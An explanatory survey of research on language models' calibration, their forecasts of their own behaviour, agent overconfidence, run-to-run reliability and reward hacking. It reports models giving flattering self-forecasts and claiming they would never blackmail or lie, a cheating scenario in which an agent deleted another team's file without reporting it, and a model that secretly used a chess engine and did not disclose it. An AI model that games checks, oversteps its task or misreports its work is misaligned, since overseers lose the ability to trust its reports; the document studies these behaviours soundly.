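A model's confidence still carries some useful information after ordinary post-training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three training methods on maths problems and found that each made confidence most useful at a different stage. After reinforcement learning, for instance, confidence was most useful for choosing among finished answers. Weighting the answers by confidence from a well-chosen part of the reasoning text beat a majority vote by 6.1 percentage points.

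Users of a chatbot usually can't see its token probabilities and have to ask it how sure it is. For post-trained models, these stated confidences tend to be better calibrated than the underlying probabilities, though still too high. They also depend on things that don't affect whether an answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

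### Forecasts of conduct

Whether a model can predict its own behaviour matters for safety. Developers can't test every situation in which people will use the model, but if it could predict its behaviour reliably, they could ask it what it would do in the situations they haven't tested.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses to prompts. They then trained a second model on the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. In one comparison, the first model's predictions about itself were correct 48.5% of the time, while the second model's predictions about the first were correct 31.8% of the time. In another, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models don't learn from its recorded behaviour.

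The advantage was weak before the special training, and the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) further objects that one model may predict a target model better than another does simply because it is more similar to the target. You would predict your twin's choices better than a stranger's, without any special access to your twin's mind. The study controlled for similarity and used models without special training. According to van Duijn and colleagues, it found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

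### Strangers to Themselves

The most thorough test so far is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). It covers nine evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions about things like loans and parole
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
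- breaking an airline's rules as a customer service agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, in fictional scenarios where the model's goals are under threat

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation with objecting users, each condition is an exam subject, and the model had to forecast how often it would give up correct answers in that subject. The main score is the correlation between forecast and actual rates across conditions. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition scores 0.

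Six of the twelve entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. Blandfort and Pawar left out pairs of model and evaluation where the measured rates were too noisy or the model never misbehaved, since there was then nothing to predict.

Their most important idea was to ask the same questions about someone else. If a model can forecast its own behaviour only as well as it can forecast that of "capable AI agents in general", its answer isn't evidence of self-knowledge. The average correlations were:

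| Information available | Who forecasts, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
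| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (a simple average) | +0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts of their own behaviour were almost useless when the models had only a description to go on. Forecasts improved when models saw the exact questions, but asking about "you" worked no better than asking about AI agents in general (the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance). The average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. A model's forecasts also matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

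This result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a good description of AI in general would then describe each model well too. Models were nearly alike in exam accuracy, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. On the tests where models differed most, the share was up to about 97%, so a general description of AI would miss much of what was true of each model.

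Some of the detailed results weakly support self-knowledge. On both airline evaluations, where models differ a lot, asking about "you" gave better forecasts than asking about AI in general (+0.11 against −0.09, and +0.22 against +0.02). But each evaluation has only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better. Across all the evaluations, forecasts based on the exact questions added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models, but this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

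Asking about "you" clearly made the models' forecasts more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they were shown the exact questions. On the exam questions, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher rates for themselves.

In some cases the models predicted that they would never misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. In the blackmail scenarios, models almost always predicted a 0% chance that they would misbehave, even when given the complete scenario.

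To test whether the models were deliberately hiding what they expected to do, Blandfort and Pawar used a method that pollsters use for embarrassing questions. The model reported how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, but not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the harmful behaviour gives an estimate for that behaviour. In a trial with the six smaller models, this method didn't improve the forecasts. That result makes deliberate concealment less likely, although the researchers say they can't fully rule it out.

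Larger models didn't do noticeably better at this. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, frontier models' forecasts from a description were 0.02 better than those of smaller models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where frontier models did better, they were also better at predicting other models.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the training data, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement didn't carry over well to other behaviours.

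*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires. Human raters saw consistent differences in how cautious the models were, but models that described themselves as cautious didn't get higher ratings for caution (a correlation of −0.14). Models' descriptions of their own wordiness were only weakly correlated with how many words they wrote (0.12).

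A model's claim that it would never do something is very weak evidence about what it will do, so it is better for developers to measure the behaviour if they can. If they can't, the behaviour of similar models is a better guide than the model's claims about itself. Asking the model how AI agents in general would behave also avoids much of the flattery in its answers about itself.

### Why another benchmark found self-knowledge

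Six months earlier, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, had come to a more positive conclusion. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

1. The model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give to a question, such as the third.
2. The model predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would favour after writing out its reasoning.
3. The model sees a text it wrote and picks which of several similar prompts produced it.
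4. The model writes clues for a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

The model had to make its predictions without reasoning text, so it couldn't write out the answer first. Models generally did better on these tasks when the subject was themselves than when it was another model, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

This is consistent with *Strangers to Themselves*, because the two studies test different kinds of prediction. Most of Introspect-Bench tests whether a model can predict one response to one prompt. To predict the third word of its answer, a model can do much of the calculation it would do to write the answer. Claude plans rhymes before it writes the line, so it isn't surprising that information about the next few words is available early. *Strangers to Themselves* tests whether a model can predict how often it behaves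 a certain way across many situations. As Blandfort and Pawar point out, no single calculation in the network needs to contain that rate.

The choice of questions matters too. Naphade and colleagues picked open-ended tasks on which models give very different answers, so general knowledge of AI helps less in predicting them. Blandfort and Pawar included evaluations where models behave alike, but estimated how much there was to know in each one.

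Introspect-Bench also has weaknesses. Every model scored above 90% on the clue game, so it hardly separates them. In the most impressive result on the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. But the prediction prompt told it to imagine a careful step-by-step analysis, which may just have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some support for this explanation in another model, Qwen3-32B. The prediction prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they think leads to a broader analysis.

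In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. The forecasts in *Strangers to Themselves* don't meet this definition, because asking a different model the same question works at least as well. The word predictions in Introspect-Bench come closer, because the few other models tested did worse at the same predictions. This isn't conclusive, since a better outside method might exist.

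### Forecasts of success on programming jobs

Before giving an agent a job, a user might want to know how likely it is to succeed, and afterwards, whether it did. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' estimates of both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to real software. A typical solution adds or changes about 100 lines across four files.

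One agent did the work, and other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. The first saw only the task and the existing code. Another also saw the finished solution. A third saw the solution too, but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. None of them could run the code.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
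| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average forecast was far too high. The estimates also barely separated successes from failures. After the work, Gemini gave nearly every solution a close to 100% chance of success, so those forecasts were about as informative as random guessing.

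All three models were slightly better at telling their successes from their failures before starting the work than after seeing the finished solution. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, none of these differences is statistically significant, but one would have expected seeing the solution to clearly improve the predictions.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, and its stated reason was that the agent might not find the exact name of the setting. After seeing a solution that looked sensible but in fact failed, the model estimated 82%.

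The researchers also asked for estimates while the work was in progress. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but was 61% after the work was done. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% between the same two points. Confidence fell by about the same amount on tasks that later succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop would not help a user much in deciding which tasks to stop early.

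### Asking for bugs

The instruction to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points compared with the ordinary review. In one case, an agent had to make a book catalogue return a new type of identifier. Its solution, which also failed, added one line. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

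Lower forecasts aren't always better informed, though, because when most solutions fail, anything that lowers a model's forecasts will improve its calibration. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the instruction lowered forecasts more for bad solutions than for good ones. GPT's forecasts fell by 12 points for bad solutions and 11 for good ones, so the instruction lowered its forecasts without making it better at spotting failures. Claude's fell by 16 and 8 points, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. These two models seem to have found some real problems, but again the differences could be due to chance.

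A simpler way to correct GPT's overconfidence was to use the known results to fit a curve that converts its ordinary forecasts into success rates. The average gap between forecast and result then fell to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. But this correction can't add information about which solutions work. Forecasts can be well calibrated even if they give every solution the same chance of success, as long as that chance matches the overall success rate.

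A bug-finding review costs $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one. The extra $0.29 is small if a bad solution would be expensive. But the bug-finding reviewers were still much too optimistic on average, so their reviews can't replace running the tests.

A good AUROC can be misleading when an agent tries the same task several times. Suppose the agent predicts an 80% chance of success for every attempt at an easy task and 30% for every attempt at a hard one. Its forecasts separate successes from failures quite well across both tasks, but they don't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore recommends also calculating the AUROC within each task. Forecasts made before the work can only be about the task or the model's general ability to do it, so they can't help someone choose between two finished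 solutions to the same task.

### Accepting a losing job

Overconfidence matters most when failure has serious consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for small programming tasks. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that knew which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

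If a contract pays $1 for success and carries a $1 penalty for failure, accepting it makes money on average only if the chance of success is above 50%. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a 73% chance of success on average, but its true success rate was 35%. An agent with those figures would expect to make 46 cents per contract (0.73 × $1 − 0.27 × $1), so it would accept. It would actually lose an average of 30 cents per contract, or $30 over 100 contracts. If the penalty were $2, the chance of success would have to be above 67%, and the agent would still accept. It would expect to make 19 cents per contract but would actually lose 95 cents on average.

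The decision rule in this example is sensible, and only the estimate is wrong. Barkan and colleagues found the same in their experiment. The decisions were roughly those of a risk-averse person who believed the models' forecasts, but the models accepted too many contracts because those forecasts were too high.

Discrimination could make the agent in the example profitable. Suppose that half of the contracts are easy, with a 60% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent forecasts 90% for the easy ones and 56% for the hard ones, which gives the same averages as before. It accepts both kinds and loses money. If its owner knew its record and allowed it to accept only contracts with forecasts above 80%, it would avoid the hard contracts and make an average of 20 cents on each easy one.

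The models could see the results of their earlier contracts, and some learned to be more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth. Its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. It already had some ability to do this, but it didn't benefit while it accepted almost every contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was above 50%, despite the failures it had just seen.

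In a separate experiment with longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked agents after every step to forecast whether they would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Models that could write reasoning text first were no better at forecasting than models that couldn't.

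### Small and frontier models in late 2026

These experiments used models from 2024 to early 2026. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared a strong open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones that can run on a laptop. The models had to predict their success at command-line tasks, such as configuring a server, from a description of the task alone.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
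|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on the easier test (TBLite) | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Overconfidence on the harder test (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

The strongest model is clearly the best calibrated. Researchers at Princeton have also found that newer agents tend to be better calibrated. But a model can become better calibrated by succeeding more often, without getting better at judging its own abilities. On the easier test, GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 42%, which means their average forecasts were about 86% and 80%. The forecasts were almost the same, but GLM-5.2's was much closer to its actual success rate.

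GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on a task that involved checking users' credentials on a live connection. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

A model that succeeds 95% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 5 percentage points, so calibration may look better as models improve and then get worse again when people give them harder work. The model that resolved nine open conjectures was far more capable than any model Kadavath and colleagues tested, yet its average forecast was about six times its success rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step of a question-answering task, even though it succeeded 72% of the time.

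GLM-5.2 was also better at recognising successful attempts. Suvarna and colleagues showed each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each job on the easier test and asked it to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. Random choice would have picked a successful attempt 42% of the time. Perfect choice would have done so 85% of the time, because some jobs had no successful attempt. Qwen3.5-9B picked a successful attempt 54% of the time, Tmax-9B 55% and GLM-5.2 65%.

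A model can forecast its success at a task fairly well but judge the results badly. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 18% chance that it would set up a system for tracking machine-learning models, which was fairly realistic, since it succeeded in one of 32 attempts. But after reviewing the attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes.

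## What happens when an agent repeats the same task

An agent may complete a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday, even with the same model, instructions and files. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a GPT-5 agent that attempted every task in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. The 78% figure measures how many of the tasks the agent can do at all, so the 36% figure is more useful to someone who plans to leave it running unsupervised.

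### Why identical runs diverge

Sampling is the obvious reason an agent's runs differ on the same task. If a model assigns an 80% probability to reading an error message first and 20% to rewriting the program immediately, about one run in five will begin with the rewrite.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but runs can still differ. In theory, the same context and weights always give the same scores. But computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the additions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*,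 name this as one reason agents vary at temperature zero. These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the system picks when two tokens have almost equal scores.

After that, the two runs have different contexts. One agent opens the tests and the other opens the README, so the harness returns different text, which leads to different next steps. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) summarises a study in which Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on 500 programming tasks. They ran six agent configurations ten times at each of two temperatures, and found that runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A configuration's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. They estimate that it takes about nine runs to detect a real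 improvement of 2 points and about 36 to detect one of 1 point, so many small differences between published scores may be due to chance.

The environment can change too. A website may load more slowly than before, or a search service may time out and return an error. An agent that takes screenshots may capture a window before it finishes opening.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in much greater depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score was the program's AUROC on a million flights the agents never saw, and the starting program scored 0.715. Six combinations of agent and model each did the task 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the combinations' averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two combinations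 would come out ahead 28–44% of the time. The larger of two models from the same family did better on average, but the smaller one still won 28% of single-run comparisons. Trying two agents once each is therefore a poor way to find out which is better.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. The older one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The newer one, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

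pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Researchers then average over all the tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts. There are ten ways to choose two of the attempts. Three of these pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different results on these measures. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task. The first agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%, while the second has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. The first is much easier to use, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

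Real agents fall between these extremes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional jobs. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 all five times.

Sonnet passed 19.3% of its attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have been very unlikely to pass any task all five times. It passed 12 tasks every time and failed 63 every time, so most of its results depended on the task rather than on luck. Chance mattered on the remaining 12 tasks, where it passed about 40% of its attempts.

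Five attempts are still a small sample, so a measurement of consistency can itself vary a lot from one occasion to the next. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet again on 50 of these tasks with the same configuration, the outcome varied between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs on 46% of them, compared with 25% of the 87 tasks in the first round.

Newer models have the same problem. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of 66 tasks in its recorded run, but on 21 of those 43 it failed at least one of its five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 tasks in its recorded run and failed at least once on 13 of them. A model chosen for one good run will probably do somewhat worse next time, because a good run is usually due in part to luck.

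### Randomness and unclear instructions

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to find out how much of the inconsistency on OSWorld comes from randomness and how much from ambiguous instructions. To remove the randomness inside the three smaller models they tested, they set the temperature to zero and used software that makes the arithmetic independent of server load. They ran each task three times.

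The share of tasks solved all three times rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. A deterministic agent repeats its mistakes as well as its successes, so the effect can be expected to differ between models. All three models still solved some tasks in only some of their runs. For instance, Qwen solved 29.3% of tasks in an average run but only 16.6% all three times. Since the same input now gave the same output, the remaining differences between runs presumably began with what the computer showed the model.

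Giving the agents a fixed plan to follow on every run didn't consistently help either. The researchers then turned to stronger models and to the instructions:

| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen in two of the runs | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
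| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than a fixed plan or zero temperature helped any of the smaller models. Suppose a user asks for a bigger heading and the grader accepts only 16 points. An agent that picks 14 points on one run and 16 on the next has understood the request both times, but it fails once. The inconsistent results come from both the vague request and the agent's randomness, because an agent that always picked 16 would pass every time.

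However, the researchers wrote the clearer instructions using the scripts that grade the tasks. They therefore knew exactly what the grader would accept, which users rarely do. The instructions also made the tasks easier, raising GPT-5's average success in a single run from 58% to 68%, so not all of the gain is in consistency. The retries depended on the grader too, because the agent retried only after the grader marked a run as failed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend that agents ask the user when an instruction is unclear, which seems sensible as long as they don't ask about everything.

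### Small errors over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance of completing the task is

P = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. Its chance of success falls below half after 69 steps. Small changes in the success rate per step matter a great deal. The chance of completing 100 steps is 90% if that rate is 99.9%, and 13% if it is 98%.

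People often use this calculation to argue that text predictors can't do long tasks. It is correct, but agents rarely satisfy its assumptions. An agent that mistypes the name of a file gets an error message back and can try again. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the formula becomes

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Repairing half of its errors raises that chance to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. The ability to recover depends on training. For example, the network trained on random journeys through Manhattan handled detours far better than the one trained on shortest routes.

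Errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never makes an error on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if its accuracy were 99% on every task. This is because the average of pⁿ over different tasks, where p is the chance of getting a step right and n is the number of steps, is always at least as high as the average of p raised to the power n. But clustering also makes retries less likely to succeed, because a task the agent has failed is probably one of the hard ones.

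The evidence on task length is harder to interpret than the formula. The reasoning models that failed at the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles had to write out every move without feedback, so the formula fits their task unusually well. In programming, Zhao and colleagues (cited by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka) found that larger tasks widened the gap between an agent's results on tests it could see and its results on hidden tests.

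Longer tasks also use more of the model's limited context. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe another study, in which Lewis kept the model and 169 programming tasks fixed, limited the context tightly and changed only how the harness managed it. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Some of the decline in success on longer tasks therefore comes from the software around the model, which developers can fix without making the model better at prediction.

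### The Princeton study

The most detailed study of agents' reliability so far is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and run code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26.

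Each model did each task five times, at temperature zero if it allowed this. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed things like date formats and the names of fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. From all this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Main findings |
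|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same actions in the same order, and cost about the same | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, format changes and rewording | High for failures and formats, but models differ a lot in how they cope with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence is calibrated and separates successes from failures | Calibration clearly better in recent models; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
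| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Far fewer violations in the newest models |

The measure for consistent results is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

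The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under the changed conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent that normally solves 80% of tasks but only 72% when they are reworded scores 0.9. To measure safety, they multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, and subtracted the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. They left safety out of the overall reliability score because a rare disaster could go unnoticed when averaged with good results on everything else.

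Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's airline tasks are more structured and can go wrong in fewer ways. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely, especially on GAIA. The models also handled broken tools better than reworded requests, the opposite of what one would expect from an experienced employee.

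Better calibration and fewer broken rules are progress. An airline's customer service agent that violates policy less often is safer, even if it solves a given task only some of the time. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and the researchers rated most violations as minor or medium in severity.

The finding that consistency has barely improved needs careful interpretation, because an agent's consistency score can fall as the agent becomes more useful. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now solves it in two runs out of five, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

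The temperature setting also complicates comparisons between old and new models. The researchers ran the older models at zero but left the reasoning models at their defaults, because users can't change the setting on those. Many of the newer models therefore had an extra source of variation, and their consistency may have improved more than the results show. For the models run at zero, the study may overestimate consistency in normal use, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

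The paper lists several other limits. Two tests cover only a small part of what agents do, and each test used a single harness. A language model judged the violations and could have made mistakes. How to choose and combine the measures is partly a matter of judgement. Also, not everyone wants consistency. If someone asks for birthday party ideas, getting the same five every time is a defect.

They also argue that reliability needs attention even as models become more capable. An agent that never failed would be consistent, but current agents are far from that point, and people keep giving them harder tasks. How much reliability matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews every change, but would be a poor choice for issuing refunds on its own.

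### Cheating rates and training

A consistent agent can still be unreliable if it keeps doing the wrong thing, such as making a task look finished when it isn't. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent exploits a loophole in how others judge its work.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

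| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models' exact ranking is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and all of these models produce text by predicting tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats so often. Sampling can explain why a model with a 4% rate cheats in one run and not in the next, but not why its rate is 4% instead of 60%.

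Training is the most likely source of the difference. When developers reward a model for passing a test, they also reward any trick that passes it. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models from learning such unintended solutions. Better training can presumably also remove this behavior, and the rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. But the models also differ in size, design and pretraining data, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that post-training is responsible.

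Training on tests with loopholes doesn't always teach a model to cheat, either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to get open models to learn to cheat. They learned very slowly or not at all unless the researchers told them to look for loopholes. Those models were not very good at finding loopholes, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

How often models cheat also depends heavily on the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check, and at least one model never took them. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a programming test, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026).

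Instructions can matter as much as the model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told an Astra model older than GPT-6.2 that it was taking a test of its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final message. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that asked the model to rely on its own thinking. It used the program in none of five further games, and lost. The model behaved the same way in every game under each set of instructions, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Hoang thinks that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted them as part of its ability, though this doesn't excuse not disclosing their use afterwards.

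An average rate also doesn't measure how predictable the cheating is. A model with a rate of 50% might cheat in every run on half of the scenarios, in which case its owner could avoid those scenarios. But it might instead cheat in half of its runs on every scenario, and then the owner would have to check every run.

### Voting and checking

Running an agent several times can make it much more reliable, depending on how one chooses among the results. Suppose it gets the right answer 70% of the time and makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least three are right is

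C(5,3) · 0.7³ · 0.3² + C(5,4) · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168

or 84%. A perfect outside check, such as a proof checker for a formal proof, needs only one right answer among the five. The chance of that is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.

If the wrong answers all differ, voting raises the chance of success from 84% to 97%, because two matching right answers beat three different wrong ones. But voting makes things worse when the agent is usually wrong in the same way. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, while a perfect check still finds a right answer among the five 92% of the time. Voting is also hard to apply to programs or reports, since two good programs rarely match line by line.

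Both calculations assume independent attempts, which is far too optimistic for most agents. If Sonnet's attempts at Agents' Last Exam had been independent, with the same 19.3% chance on every task, a perfect check would have found at least one success among five attempts on 66% of the tasks. The actual figure was 28%, or 24 of 87. A majority of the five attempts succeeded on at most 18 tasks, or 21%, which is hardly better than the 19.3% for a single attempt. More attempts help only with tasks that an agent sometimes solves.

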